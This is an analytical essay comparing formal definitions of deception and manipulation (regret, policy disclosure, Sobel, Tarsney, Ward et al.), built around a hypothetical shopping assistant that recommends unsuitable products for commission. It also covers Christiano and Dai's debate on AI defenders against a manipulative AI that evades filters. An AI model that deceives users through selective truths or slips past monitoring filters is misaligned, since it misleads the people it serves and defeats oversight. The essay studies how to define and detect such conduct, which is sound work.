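Koessler and Skreta apply the idea to a sender who chooses only what information to reveal. A safe policy there is one whose recommendations the receiver would still want to follow after learning the state or, equivalently, one that always leaves the receiver with zero regret. Myerson's condition is therefore stricter than policy disclosure, which keeps the state hidden. The assistant with 20 bad recommendations passes policy disclosure but isn't safe, because a shopper who learned the state would refuse all 20.

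A safe policy always exists in this setting, since the sender can reveal everything, but the sender may have little reason to choose it. Myerson shows that a safe mechanism resolves the principal's dilemma if it is also undominated, meaning that no other workable mechanism is better for the principal in some states and worse in none. Full disclosure is dominated in the shopping assistant's case. Under full disclosure, the assistant sells the 30 products that fit, while under the policy with 20 bad recommendations it sells those 30 and 20 more.

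### Five hard cases

The tests are easiest to compare on cases where we already have some sense of the right answer. The table covers five such cases. The payoffs in the party and doctor examples are invented for illustration.

In the party example, a host invites a friend to "a quiet dinner" that is really a surprise party. The friend would come either way. Arriving unsuspecting is worth 3 to the friend and 3 to the host, while arriving fully informed is worth 2 to the friend and 1 to the host. In the doctor example, a doctor tells a patient that a treatment has "a good chance" of working when the chance is one in five, and the patient agrees to it. A fully informed patient would have gone home. Going home is worth 3 to the patient and 1 to the doctor, while treatment is worth 1 to the patient and 2 to the doctor.

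| Case | Actual response | Informed response | Receiver's regret | Gain from ignorance | Policy-disclosure test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant recommends everything, including a product that doesn't fit | Buys | Walks away | 1 | 1 | Fails |
| Host hides a surprise party | Arrives unsuspecting | Arrives knowing | −1 | 2 | Passes if parties are rare |
| Doctor softens every bad prognosis | Has treatment | Goes home | 2 | 1 | Fails |
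| Assistant never comments, and the product fits | Walks away | Buys | 1 | −1 | Passes |
| Assistant falsely says that a product that fits was made locally | Buys | Buys | 0 | 0 | Passes if we look only at the purchase |

The formula doesn't allow the negative regret in the party example, because it makes the receiver's payoff depend only on the state and on what they do, while the friend also enjoys not knowing. Ward et al. prove that a truthful signal gives its target the highest possible payoff, provided that the signaler's choice doesn't affect the target in any other way. Telling someone about their surprise party does affect them in another way, because it spoils the surprise. If payoffs can also depend on what the receiver knows, ignorance can be good for them and regret can be negative.

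The gain test alone would count the host as deceptive, because the host gains 2. The combined rule doesn't, because the friend has no regret. Under policy disclosure, the verdict depends on how often the host does this. If one in twenty of the host's quiet dinners is really a party, a friend who knows that will still arrive with little suspicion. If the host throws one every year on the friend's birthday, a friend who knows that will expect the party, and the trick won't work.

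The silent assistant fails only the regret test. Because of the silence, the shopper misses a good product and the assistant misses a commission. A shopper who knew that the assistant never comments would still walk away. Calling this deception seems wrong, although a company would have good reason to fix it. The 0-or-1 game from the discussion of charades gives a similar result. When the sender always says 0 and the receiver always guesses 0, regret is 1 and the gain is −1 whenever the state is 1. When the sender reports the state honestly, regret and gain are both zero, so honest messages pass the payoff tests even though they failed the literal test.

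### Does it matter if the receiver approves later?

Most people who are tricked into attending their own party are glad of it afterwards. If the friend is too, that is evidence for our assumption about the payoffs, that the friend prefers to be surprised. A friend who hates surprises might have stayed at home if they had known. Regret is then positive, and the host has something to apologize for. The invitation was false either way, but the friend's approval bears on whether they have any complaint.

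The friend is also well placed to judge the host, because the friend learns the truth the same evening, as the plan requires. A seller of unsuitable products hopes the buyer never finds out, and a buyer who never does may stay grateful for years. Later approval therefore counts for little unless the person giving it has learned what the sender concealed.

Sobel mentions two reasons why a doctor might deceive a patient for the patient's benefit. One is to spare the patient painful news. If the patient would have chosen the treatment anyway, softening the odds is much like the surprise party, and a patient who later says they preferred not to know gives us reason to put their regret at zero or below. The other is to prevent a choice the doctor thinks is a mistake, as in the table, where the doctor steers a patient who would rather have gone home. Later approval is much weaker support in this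 case, because the doctor is replacing the patient's judgment with their own.

Relying on patients' later approval is a problem partly because not all of them may survive to give or refuse it. The treatment works for one patient in five. That patient may be grateful that the doctor kept them from giving up, but the other four may die before they can object. Even a survivor's gratitude may depend more on luck than on whether the doctor should have hidden the odds. The doctor also has to decide what to say before the patient can approve, and is likely to be too confident that the patient will be grateful later.

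Asking in advance is more reliable. Some patients tell their doctor that they don't want to hear the odds. These patients know how to interpret the encouragement that follows, so the doctor's words pass the policy-disclosure test. Advance permission is harder to get for a surprise party, but a friend who has often said that they love surprises has come close to giving it.

### A lie that changes no action

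In the last row of the table, the shopper would have bought the product wherever it was made. The lie causes no regret and earns the assistant nothing, so it passes both payoff tests. It also passes policy disclosure if we consider only the purchase, because a shopper who knew that the assistant lies about origins would still want a product that fits.

Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues point out that a technically false claim can bring a listener closer to the truth if their prior is far enough off, and that a false claim can lead a listener to act more in line with their own goals. Suppose a shopper wrongly discounts everything the assistant says by half. An exaggerated recommendation might get them to buy a product that suits them, as full information would have done, so regret and gain would again be zero.

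The payoffs cover only the decision at hand, so we can't conclude from them that such lies are harmless and that a standard should ignore them. The shopper may repeat the claim about local manufacture to a friend, or pay more next time for something from the same factory. In principle we could add every later decision to the calculation, but nobody evaluating an assistant could list them all. Many people would also object to the lie even if it never affected anything they did.

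Some evidence suggests that people's judgments of deception depend on more than the listener's losses. Abdulhai and colleagues (2024) asked 50 people to rate how deceptive a speaker was in conversations about a house sale, nutrition advice and small talk between colleagues. The correlation between these ratings and the listener's loss of payoff was 0.34 for the house sale, 0.17 for nutrition and 0.26 for small talk. The correlations were higher for a measure based on the listener's beliefs (0.67, 0.25 and 0.37) and highest for a combination of the two (0.70, 0.37 and 0.48). The researchers measured losses relative to the prior, so losses measured relative to full information might correlate more or less strongly with the ratings.

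We therefore need to add something to the payoff tests, and the simplest addition is a rule against lying. Some AI developers' written rules for their models already prohibit even small lies. Such a rule catches the claim about local manufacture without any calculation, and it also catches the made-up review. But it forbids the host's invitation unless we make an exception for people who would welcome the surprise. It also misses true remarks that mislead the shopper about where the product was made, such as "the company's workshop is just down the road" when that workshop makes something else.

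A test of the receiver's beliefs would also catch the remark about the workshop, but it can't rely on the decision the shopper has just made. Ward and colleagues define someone as believing a statement if they act as though they know it is true and would have acted differently had they known it was false. The shopper would have bought the product in either case, so by this definition they don't believe that it was made locally, and the assistant hasn't deceived them about it. An evaluator would have to find out what the shopper believes in some other way, such as asking where they think the product was made.

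## How much the imagined receiver knows and understands

So far we have assumed that the imagined receiver can make full use of the sender's information. But suppose a seller hands over a sixty-page contract with a restocking fee on page 41, and the shopper has two minutes to sign. The seller has withheld nothing, yet the shopper misses the fee. If the imagined receiver also has only two minutes, they miss it too, so regret is zero and the definition doesn't count the seller as deceptive. If the imagined receiver has an afternoon to read the contract and understands it, regret is positive.

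"Full information" is ambiguous in other ways too. It could include every fact or only those relevant to the decision, and it could mean what the sender privately knows or what anyone could look up.

### Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions

Tarsney gives the imagined receiver all the relevant information available to humanity as a whole, for instance on the public internet, and enough time to think, given how hard the question is. Tarsney calls these conditions semi-ideal because the receiver may still reason badly or draw the wrong conclusion. An experimenter could approximate these conditions and observe what people then believe, but nobody can observe what a perfectly rational version of someone would think.

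On this account, a statement is deceptive about a question if it tends to move the listener's beliefs away from those they would endorse under semi-ideal conditions. It is manipulative about a choice if it tends to move their behavior away from what they would endorse under those conditions. Suppose a shopper gives a product a 0.3 chance of fitting and would settle on 0.6 after reading everything available. A statement that lowers the estimate is deceptive, and so is one that raises it above 0.9, because both leave the estimate further from 0.6 than it was before.

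Measuring how far apart two choices are is harder, so Tarsney compares the option the listener picks with the one they would have picked if the speaker had not intervened. The statement is manipulative if the listener, looking back from semi-ideal conditions, would consider the option they picked worse. This comparison, like measuring losses relative to the prior, misses some withholding, such as the home seller's silence about a bad roof.

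A well-informed person's own choice can be a poor guide for someone who knows less, so Tarsney asks what people would endorse. A buyer who knew the roof was sound would skip the inspection but would advise a buyer who didn't know to pay for one. Tarsney's standard uses the informed buyer's advice, while the regret formula uses that buyer's own choice and so counts the inspection fee as a loss even though paying it was sensible.

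The definitions don't mention the speaker's beliefs, intentions or payoffs. By contrast, Dung (2025) holds in *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models* that a system can deceive only if it can produce false beliefs in others to achieve its own goals. Tarsney also drops the common requirement that manipulation be covert, since an advertisement can manipulate people who know what it is for. Because the definitions leave out the speaker, honest mistakes can count as deception. The tennis umpire who sincerely calls a ball in would be deceptive if a public replay showed it landing out. This may be acceptable, since Tarsney is proposing a strict standard for AI systems rather than an account of blame.

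One could instead judge a statement by whether it brings the listener closer to the truth, or to what the evidence supports. Tarsney rejects this standard because it could reward a system for deceiving people for their own good. It might, for example, reward a system for concealing evidence about a vaccine's side effects to lead people to the justified belief that vaccines are generally safe. The system's developers or regulators would probably have to decide which beliefs were justified. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion, which uses honest arguments so that people authentically endorse their new beliefs.

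Some people would read every public record on vaccines, think about them for a month and still conclude that vaccines are dangerous. Because Tarsney's definition relies on what the informed receiver would endorse, an accurate statement that reassured such a person would count as deceptive. We could prevent this by also giving the imagined receiver good judgment, but then we would have to decide what good judgment is, which Tarsney was trying to avoid.

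### Why people can't do all the testing

To apply these definitions experimentally, we could record what people believe or choose before and after they hear from an AI system, then compare both with what they endorse once they have the relevant information and time to consider it. We would need to repeat this for many people and questions, which Tarsney concedes is "not remotely realistic" at scale. Testing a single model would take at least thousands of hours of human work, and companies can cheaply produce modified versions, any of which might be more misleading than the original.

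Tarsney therefore proposes to automate most of the work with defensive systems, AI systems trained to spot misleading statements and add context. Researchers would run the expensive human experiment perhaps once for each generation of AI. They would then train the defensive system to make statements that affect people's beliefs and choices the way a long inquiry does.

Tarsney expects such a defender to have some advantages even over a more capable deceiver. It is usually easier to lead people toward what they would believe on reflection than away from it, and a liar has to keep each new statement consistent with the earlier ones. But these advantages may not be enough against a powerful system that needs to deceive someone only once or twice.

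### Public records and private data

Tarsney's definition gives strange results when the speaker knows something that the public doesn't. Suppose ratings are public, but only the shopping assistant knows whether a product fits, because it has seen the shopper's past returns. For a highly rated product, a shopper who had read every public record would put the chance of a fit at 24/40, or 0.6. An ordinary credulous shopper starts at 0.3. The table shows the results if we measure distance as the difference between probabilities and assume that the better-informed shopper would endorse their own estimate for the ordinary shopper.

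| Statement about a highly rated product | Shopper's belief after hearing it | Compared with public records (0.6) | Compared with public records and the assistant's data (0 or 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Buyers rate this highly," and it doesn't fit | 0.6 | Not deceptive | Deceptive |
| "This suits you," and it doesn't fit | 1 | Deceptive | Deceptive |
| "This suits you," and it fits | 1 | Deceptive | Not deceptive |

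If the imagined receiver has only public records, the selective truth passes because it leads the shopper to the belief those records support. The honest recommendation fails because it leads the shopper to a belief the records don't support, although the assistant has better evidence. Giving the imagined receiver the assistant's private data corrects both results.

The public records are still useful. Suppose an assistant recommends a kettle without having read the widely reported news that the kettle catches fire. The assistant has no private information to hide, so it would pass a standard based only on the sender's knowledge. We may want to hold a system that millions of people consult responsible for what it could easily have looked up. A standard that combines the sender's knowledge with the public records does this, but it measures carelessness as well as exploitation, and an evaluator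 should keep the two separate when deciding what to fix.

### Christiano and Dai on defending against manipulation

In an online exchange, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano and Wei Dai, who writes about philosophy and AI risk, discussed whether a defensive system could protect people from an AI trying to change their minds. Christiano imagined a future in which automated systems read most messages before people do and warn them about each message's intended effect. Dai asked how this would work if an attacker told an AI to talk to Christiano for as long as necessary to convert him to some ideology, while avoiding anything a filter would flag. Each message might look like part of a normal conversation.

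Dai considered a filter that learns what a person would naturally say and treats anything unusual as a sign that an attacker has manipulated them. People who had changed their minds for good reasons would then look suspicious, and the filters would influence which moral and philosophical ideas people dared to discuss. Christiano instead wanted to examine the effects of a message directly, without guessing whether the sender was malicious. If an attacker generates many messages and picks the one it expects to mislead the target most, an equally capable defender should be able to predict the same effect.

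Christiano supported this with a simple model. Let J be the judgment that a user would reach through ideal deliberation, and let V be the judgment they actually reach. The defender wants to act on J but can only observe V. An attacker who knows K sends the user a message M in order to change V. If the defender also knows K, its estimate of J after seeing M and V satisfies

E[ E[J | K, M, V] | K, M ] = E[J | K, M] = E[J | K]

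E means the expected, or average, value given the information after the bar. The first equality holds because a rational receiver's posterior equals their prior on average. *Two-Sided Plausibility Constraints in Persuasion* (2026) shows that this is true however much the receiver knows at the start. The second equality holds because the attacker knew only K when choosing M, so the message reveals nothing about J to a defender who already knows K. The attacker therefore can't choose a message that it expects to push the defender's estimate up or down.

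The shopping example illustrates the first rule. Out of every 100 products, the assistant recommends 30 good ones and 20 bad ones. The rational shopper's estimate of the chance that a product is good is then 0.6 for half the products and 0 for the other half, which averages to the prior of 0.3. But the assistant knows which products are bad, so it can predict that its recommendation will raise the shopper's estimate for those 20 from 0.3 to 0.6. The protection in Christiano's model depends on the defender knowing everything relevant that the attacker knows.

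To see how the defender uses the user's judgment, suppose a shopper would, on reflection, endorse buying 30 of every 100 products. Their quick verdict normally matches their reflective judgment nine times in ten. An attacker, who also doesn't know the reflective judgment, sends a very persuasive message that gets the shopper to say yes to every product they would endorse and to half of those they wouldn't.

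| | No message | Message, and the defender knows its effect | Message, and the defender doesn't know its effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the shopper says yes | 34% | 65% | 65% |
| Defender's estimate after a yes | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.79 |
| Defender's estimate after a no | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Defender's average estimate | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.53 |

The message nearly doubles how often the shopper says yes, but a defender who knows this gives each yes less weight, so the defender's average estimate doesn't change.

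The shopper still loses something. Suppose the defender buys only when its estimate is at least one half, and that a purchase is worth 1 if the shopper would endorse it on reflection and −1 otherwise. Without the message, the defender makes 27 good purchases and 7 bad ones in every 100 cases, for an average gain of 0.2 per case. With the message, it can't trust a yes enough to buy anything, so the gain is zero. A rival shop could therefore prevent the sale by sending an overenthusiastic advertisement for the product. Christiano recognized that such a message makes the user's judgment less informative. The defender would do better to block the message, or attach a warning, before the shopper reads it.

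### Where the protection fails

In the last column of the table, the defender is less capable than the attacker. The defender treats each yes as if nobody had influenced the shopper, and its average estimate rises from 0.30 to 0.53. It then buys 65 of every 100 products, and 35 of those purchases are mistakes. An unaided human talking to a more capable AI is in much the same position.

A defender can be as capable as the attacker and still lack information about how the attacker chose its words. Christiano considered an attacker that generates several things a person might plausibly say and sends whichever most favors its conclusion. The defender can see that the message favors the conclusion, but can't see the messages the attacker discarded. Christiano expected the defender to notice after a few rounds, as the errors kept pointing in the same direction. Until then, it can't easily tell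 whether the attacker is selecting messages in a biased way or the conclusion just has good arguments behind it. A fully informed receiver should therefore also know what else the sender considered saying.

Dai worried most about conversations on moral and philosophical questions. An AI might lead someone to a false conclusion through an error that neither they nor their defender could detect, since nobody has an agreed method for telling good philosophical reasoning from bad. In the model's terms, we don't know how to define J. Christiano agreed that we have no definition of the real ideal process, and added that it may have to involve many people reasoning together. He thought people could postpone the hardest questions until they were safer from manipulation, but wasn't sure they would stop arguing about them in the meantime.

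The attacker may also know things about third parties that the defender doesn't. If a shopper relies on a friend's opinion of a product, and only the seller knows that the friend is paid to praise it, the defender will give that opinion too much weight. Christiano noted that an AI's deference to its user may not work like weighing evidence. An assistant that has to follow instructions might place the order even if it suspected that someone had manipulated the user into asking for it.

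Even honest people who share all their evidence can expect to change each other's beliefs if they start from different priors. *Information Validates the Prior* (2020) proves that, under certain conditions, each person expects more informative evidence to bring the other's average belief closer to their own prior. Suppose a seller sincerely believes a product has a 0.8 chance of fitting, a shopper believes the chance is 0.3, and a test would show whether it fits. The seller expects the shopper's belief after the test to average 0.8, while the shopper expects it to average 0.3. A speaker's confidence that they will change someone's mind therefore doesn't prove manipulation, because someone who believes the evidence will support them would also be confident.

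### Does every message mislead someone?

We probably can't avoid these difficulties by requiring that a message never move anyone's beliefs away from the truth. The essay *truthfulness standards and credibility*, which criticizes proposals to hold AI systems to a standard of truthfulness, argues that almost no message could meet this requirement. Suppose an AI remarks that Steve is the kind of person who would wear slippers to a baseball game. Listeners will adjust their guesses about Steve's age, job, manners and much else, and some of those guesses will get worse. If one worse guess is enough to make a remark misleading, nearly every remark is. But if we allow worse guesses as long as most guesses improve, a speaker can deceive people about the one thing that matters.

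We can prove a version of this in the simple model. When a credulous receiver hears a true statement that rules out some states, Bayes' rule divides the probability of each remaining state by their combined probability. Every remaining state becomes more likely, including the false ones. In every 100 products, 30 fit the shopper, and 24 of those are highly rated. Saying "This suits you" about one of the other six is true and helpful, but it raises the shopper's estimate that the product is highly rated from 0.4 to 0.8. Among true statements, only the whole truth and statements that rule out nothing avoid this problem, and the whole truth about a real product is too long to say.

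We therefore have to decide which errors matter, and the essay argues that we can't do this without considering what people value. A simplification that is good for one purpose may be bad for another. A short safety notice might have room for only one of two risks, and readers who care more about the other could fairly call the notice negligent. Schoolteachers choose simplified models based on what the child needs to learn next. If a standard of honesty has to identify the errors that each user would object to, it comes close to requiring an AI to understand and serve what each user wants, which is most of the alignment problem.

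### Limiting the test to what matters for the decision

The best reply is to limit the test to material errors, which are those that would change the receiver's decision if corrected. The shopper's mistake about ratings isn't material, because they would still buy the product after learning that it had poor ratings but suited them. When the assistant says only that buyers rate a product highly, a mistake about whether it suits the shopper is material, because they wouldn't buy it if they knew it didn't. Tarsney's definitions are already close to this, since they apply to a particular question or choice.

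This limit matches common usage quite well. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) gives examples from several fields, such as tricking patients into procedures they would otherwise refuse and tricking voters into supporting candidates they would otherwise reject.

Whether a fact is material depends on what else the receiver knows. A shopper who knows that a product fits can ignore its ratings, but for one who knows nothing about fit, a high rating raises the chance that it fits from 0.3 to 0.6 and makes it worth buying. We also can't check facts one at a time. Suppose a drill comes with two batteries, both dead, and the shopper needs only one. Learning that one battery is dead wouldn't stop them from buying the drill, but learning that both are dead would. The regret test handles this correctly because it gives the imagined receiver all the facts together. We can also use it to choose between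 two incomplete messages, by preferring the one that leaves the receiver with less regret on average.

With materiality, the standard still depends on values, but they are the receiver's rather than the sender's or a regulator's. That works well when someone is deciding whether to buy a drill, because we know roughly what they want from one. It works less well for a general-purpose chatbot. A person who asks about Steve may be thinking of hiring him, marrying him or buying him a birthday present, and it may be unclear which. The chatbot could respond with a clarifying question, or it could guard against the mistakes that a typical person asking would care about.

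The essay on truthfulness standards also points out that an AI needs to know a user well to avoid misleading them in ways that matter, but the same knowledge would help it mislead them without getting caught. A user who asks the AI whether it has misled them also has to know which subjects to ask about. Materiality answers the objection that honest speech is impossible, but an evaluator still has to find out what users are trying to decide.

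### Keeping secrets without misleading

Senders have good reason to keep some material facts private. A shopping assistant may know another customer's medical history or the lowest price a seller would accept. A shopper who knew that price would offer less, so the regret test flags the assistant's silence about it, even though most people expect sellers to keep such things to themselves.

In *The Onion Test for Personal and Institutional Honesty*, Messinger and Critch offer a way to distinguish privacy from deception. They compare a person or an organization to an onion, whose layers people discover as they get to know it better. Each layer may hide what is inside, but it shouldn't mislead people about what kind of thing is there. Someone passes the test if they say that they keep their health private and later turn out to have gout and diabetes. They fail if they ask to take notes on a conversation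 and then use them to mock the other person in a group chat. The listener's expectations also matter, so the note-taker wouldn't need to give a warning if everybody mocked each other in group chats.

Critch, who came up with the idea, reports having used it since 2008 without telling a lie. Messinger uses it more as a check, asking what people would be shocked to find out and how to prepare them for it.

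The onion test resembles the policy-disclosure test, but it requires the sender to actually give people an outline of the policy, unless they would expect it anyway. An assistant could pass the test by saying that it earns commissions and can't discuss the amounts. It would fail if it called itself an independent adviser without mentioning the commissions.

A refusal to answer also has to be consistent. Suppose an assistant says "few people return this" when return rates are low and "I can't discuss return rates" when they are high. Shoppers who notice the pattern learn that a refusal means high return rates, while the rest assume the assistant never discusses them. To keep the secret without misleading anyone, the assistant has to refuse in both cases, so it can't tell shoppers when return rates are low. Saying "I don't know" is worse than refusing, because it is a lie, and shoppers who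 think the assistant is well informed may conclude that there is nothing to know.

Messinger admits that refusing to comment may not always be enough, and that taking too much care not to mislead can reveal that a secret exists. A reviewer of the essay pointed out that "I keep my finances private" leaves people free to guess wildly. A friend might assume the speaker is poor, pay for several dinners and be annoyed to learn that the speaker is rich. For information that might be dangerous to share, one reader of *the onion test for integrity*, a copy of the essay on another forum, suggested announcing in advance, "I won't tell you things I think will make you worse off." Another reader found this patronizing and objected that it doesn't indicate what kind of information is missing.

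A vague warning of this kind also doesn't help much with a decision. A warning is too vague if the receiver would act differently on learning what kind of fact the sender is withholding. A shopper who hears that the seller has a secret minimum price will keep bargaining, because they already assumed there was one. But they probably won't buy a heater if the assistant says it has safety information about the heater that it can't share. If the assistant says only that some company information is confidential, and the shopper buys the heater, the sale still depends on the shopper not knowing there was a safety problem to ask about.

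## Definitions that compare the receiver's beliefs with the truth

Definitions based on the receiver's beliefs can cover lies that change no action, such as the one about local manufacture. The payoff tests miss these lies. Tarsney's account belongs to this family, although its standard is what the listener would endorse after a long inquiry. The definitions below instead use the truth, or the sender's best estimate of it, as the standard. They differ on how to treat receivers who are merely uncertain and on whether the sender's aims matter.

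### Whether a better message was available

Sobel calls a message deceptive if the sender could have sent another one that would have left the receiver's beliefs nearer the truth. Write µ(· | m) for the receiver's probabilities for all the states after the message m, and let θ be the true state. Then m is deceptive if there is another message n, after which the receiver would give θ some probability, for which

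µ(· | m) = p × µ(· | n) + (1 − p) × ρ

Here p is at least 0 and less than 1, and ρ is a probability distribution that assigns zero to the true state. The beliefs after m are thus a mixture of the beliefs after n and beliefs that are entirely wrong. Equivalently, switching from n to m lowers the probability of the true state, and lowers no other state's probability by a larger proportion.

Suppose 30 of every 100 products fit, and the assistant recommends those 30 plus 20 that don't. A shopper who knows this puts the chance of a fit at 0.6 after a bad recommendation. After silence, they would have known that the product didn't fit. Mixing 40% of that true belief with 60% of a false certainty that the product fits gives 0.6, so p is 0.4 and the recommendation is deceptive. The shopper has made no mistake, since 0.6 is the right estimate given the policy. The 30 true recommendations aren't deceptive,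 because silence would have left the shopper further from the truth. Under policy disclosure, none of the 50 recommendations is deceptive.

Sobel considers two properties of this definition essential: a sender can always avoid deceiving, and no message can deceive a receiver whose beliefs are the same whatever the sender says. An assistant that recommends every product therefore deceives nobody if rational shoppers would keep their prior beliefs even if it unexpectedly stayed silent. If they would take silence as proof that a product is a bad match, then recommending a bad match is deceptive, even though they don't buy it either way.

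The definition covers a lot of ordinary speech. Suppose a product fits and buyers rate it highly, but the assistant says only "this suits you." A credulous shopper then puts the chance of a high rating at 0.8, and would have put it at 1 after hearing the whole truth. If the model includes ratings, this helpful recommendation is deceptive. Sobel concedes that the definition may permit too much deception, and also defines a narrower property. A message m is strongly deceptive if some n that produces different beliefs satisfies

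µ(· | n) = p × µ(· | m) + (1 − p) × I(θ)

where I(θ) means certainty that the state is θ. The beliefs after n must now lie on a straight line between the beliefs after m and the truth. With two states the two definitions agree, but with more states three sets of beliefs rarely line up. There is an important exception, however. If the receiver would believe the whole truth, then n can be the whole truth and p can be 0, so every partial truth is strongly deceptive. The narrower definition therefore doesn't rescue the helpful recommendation.

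Both definitions also treat all false states alike. If a drill runs for ten hours, then by either definition a shopper who is certain it runs for nine is as wrong as one who is certain it runs for one. Sobel suggests that when states have a natural order, we could count some errors as closer to the truth than others.

### When deception does damage

The link between deception and damage, meaning harm that another message would have avoided, depends on what the receiver wants. Suppose the receiver gets a prize only for the action that matches the true state, such as opening the right one of several doors. Sobel proves that in this case, for any deceptive message, another message would have served the receiver at least as well. For any message that isn't deceptive, there are some prizes for which it does no damage.

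Moving a receiver's beliefs straight toward the truth never leads them to an action that is worse for them in the true state, whatever their preferences. A strongly deceptive message is therefore damaging whenever the better message would have changed the receiver's best action. The bad recommendation meets this condition because the shopper would have walked away after silence and avoided a loss of 1.

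The shopper may still be right to keep listening, since following the assistant's advice is better on average than ignoring it. Sobel makes the same point about cheap talk, where a rational receiver can know that some messages will harm them and still have no better option than to keep listening. If the sender and receiver have identical payoffs, no message the sender uses in equilibrium is damaging.

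These results depend on comparing a message with its alternatives. Sobel rejects the receiver's prior belief as a baseline because it can make a message count as deceptive even when the choice of message has no effect. For example, a shopper might become certain that a product fits as soon as the assistant contacts them, whatever it says. If the product doesn't fit, every message leaves the shopper further from the truth than their prior belief, so the assistant can't avoid deceiving them by that standard.

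Using the prior as the baseline is also too lenient about partial disclosure. Suppose a product neither fits nor has good ratings, and the assistant says only that buyers don't rate it highly. A credulous shopper's probability that it doesn't fit rises from 0.7 to 0.9, which is closer to the truth than the prior. Sobel's definition still counts the remark as deceptive, because the assistant could have said outright that the product doesn't fit.

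### Bluffs

In Sobel's terms, a bluff is a charade that is also deceptive. Poker is the usual example. In a simplified version, the pot holds $1 and the first player has a winning hand half the time. The first player can bet another $1 or check, in which case the better hand takes the pot. If the first player bets, the opponent can fold or call with $1. In equilibrium, the first player bets every winning hand and half of the losing ones, and the opponent calls half the time.

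A bet therefore comes from a winning hand two times in three, which leaves the opponent indifferent between calling and folding. Betting on a losing hand is deceptive, because checking would have revealed that the hand was bad. It is also a charade, because an opponent who could see the cards would call and the bettor would lose $1, whereas checking would lose nothing. But the bet isn't a lie, because it has no accepted meaning. The opponent isn't naive either, because they know how often such bets are bluffs, and they still fold half the time.

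The shopping assistant's false recommendation is deceptive and damaging, but it isn't a bluff when messages carry no penalty, because it isn't a charade. If lies carry a penalty of 0.3, the same recommendation becomes a bluff. Adding the charade condition to a definition based on beliefs therefore makes it depend on small penalties, as the literal test does.

One of Sobel's own examples seems to have this problem. In a model by the economist Kristóf Madarász, a sender earns a bonus for reporting good news but pays a larger penalty if the receiver audits the report and finds it false. Sobel classes a false report as a bluff, reasoning that the sender wouldn't make it to an informed receiver. But audits cost money, and a receiver who already knew the truth would have no reason to pay for one. The sender would then keep the bonus and still have reason to make the same report, so by the formal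 definition it isn't a charade.

### Whether the truth becomes more surprising

One proposal calls a message deceptive if the sender expects it to make the receiver more surprised to learn the truth. Surprise, a quantity from information theory, measures how far the receiver's beliefs are from the truth. The surprise of an outcome, in bits, is −log₂ of the probability that someone gave it. An outcome given a probability of one half has a surprise of 1 bit, and one given a probability of zero has infinite surprise.

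The first attempt at a formula compares the receiver's beliefs with the sender's. Let A be the sender's probabilities for the states, B the receiver's before the message and Bₘ the receiver's after it. The divergence between A and B is

D(A ‖ B) = Σ A(θ) × log₂[A(θ) ÷ B(θ)]

where the sum runs over the states. It is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are the same, and grows when B gives little probability to states that A considers likely. The message is deceptive if

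E[D(A ‖ Bₘ)] > E[D(A ‖ B)]

with the average, E, taken over the sender's uncertainty about what the receiver thinks.

This gives the wrong answer for an honest patient describing symptoms to a cardiologist. Suppose the patient thinks that two causes are equally likely, and so does the cardiologist before hearing the symptoms. The patient expects the cardiologist to become 90% sure of one cause and to be right nine times in ten. The expected divergence between their beliefs rises from 0 to 0.74 bits, so the formula calls the patient deceptive. But the patient also expects the truth to surprise the cardiologist less, by 0.47 bits on average instead of 1. The corrected condition therefore uses surprise directly:

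E[−log₂ Bₘ(θ)] > E[−log₂ B(θ)]

The average now also covers the true state and accounts for the sender's belief that the receiver may know more than the sender does. The two formulas give the same result when the sender already knows the state, as the shopping assistant does.

When the assistant recommends a bad product to a credulous shopper, the surprise of learning that it doesn't fit rises from 0.5 bits to infinity. For a shopper who knows that 20 of the 50 recommendations are bad, it rises from 0.5 to 1.3 bits. The message is deceptive in both cases, but the policy still informs the second shopper on average, since her mean surprise over all 100 products falls from 0.88 to 0.49 bits. Judging the policy by whether it misinforms people on average therefore gives a different verdict from judging each message by what the assistant knew when it sent it.

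The measure works less well on selective truths. When the assistant says "buyers rate this highly" about a product that doesn't fit, a credulous shopper's estimate of a bad match falls from 0.7 to 0.4, so the truth about fit becomes more surprising. But the probability of the full true state, "highly rated and doesn't fit," rises from 0.16 to 0.4, so the full truth becomes less surprising. Any informative true statement has this second effect on a credulous receiver, because it rules out false states and so raises the probability of the true one. The measure can therefore detect this kind of deception only if someone first chooses which question matters, in this case whether the product fits.

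### Ward and colleagues: intention without mind-reading

Ward and colleagues stay closer to the traditional definition, but replace its mental terms with facts about how the parties would behave in other circumstances. They work with structural causal games, which are diagrams of chance events, decisions and payoffs with arrows showing what affects what and what each player can observe. As *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* sets out the definition, a sender deceives a receiver about a proposition if:

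- the sender intentionally causes the receiver's decision;
- the receiver believes the proposition, and it is false; and
- the sender does not believe it.

The tests of belief and intention use different counterfactuals. We test the shopper's belief by changing what they observe about the product and seeing whether they act differently. We test the assistant's intention by holding the shopper's decision fixed. The table shows the assistant's payoff when the product doesn't fit and the actual shopper is credulous.

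| Message | Actual shopper | Informed shopper | Shopper certain to buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie, if lying is free | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Lie, if lying costs 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| Silence | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The literal test uses the second column of payoffs, and the test of intention uses the third. Guaranteeing the sale is different from informing the shopper, who may be certain to buy but know nothing about the product. If the sale were certain, the assistant would do at least as well by staying silent, so getting the sale was its reason for lying. When lying itself doesn't lower the assistant's payoff, silence and lying tie. The test of intention treats a tie as evidence of intent, whereas the literal test clears the sender.

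A true recommendation also meets the condition on intention, so only the false belief distinguishes the lie from it. The definition therefore still relies on informing the receiver, but to identify what the receiver believes rather than to predict what the sender would say.

Belief in this sense has no degrees. A shopper who thinks a product has a 0.6 chance of fitting buys it, as they would if they were certain, so they count as believing that it fits. If the price were high enough that they would buy only at a probability of 0.7 or more, they would not buy it after the same message. They would then count as believing, correctly, that it doesn't fit, so whether a message deceives someone can depend on the price.

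The sender's belief is also judged by its behavior. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, adapt the definition to algorithms and suggest testing an algorithm's belief by changing its input and seeing whether its behavior changes. An assistant that recommends everything would say "this suits you" whether or not the product did, so by this test it doesn't believe even its true recommendations. A sincere but mistaken adviser would stop recommending a product on learning that it was unsuitable. Starace and colleagues call the adviser's influence persuasion, because the adviser acts as though the claim were true.

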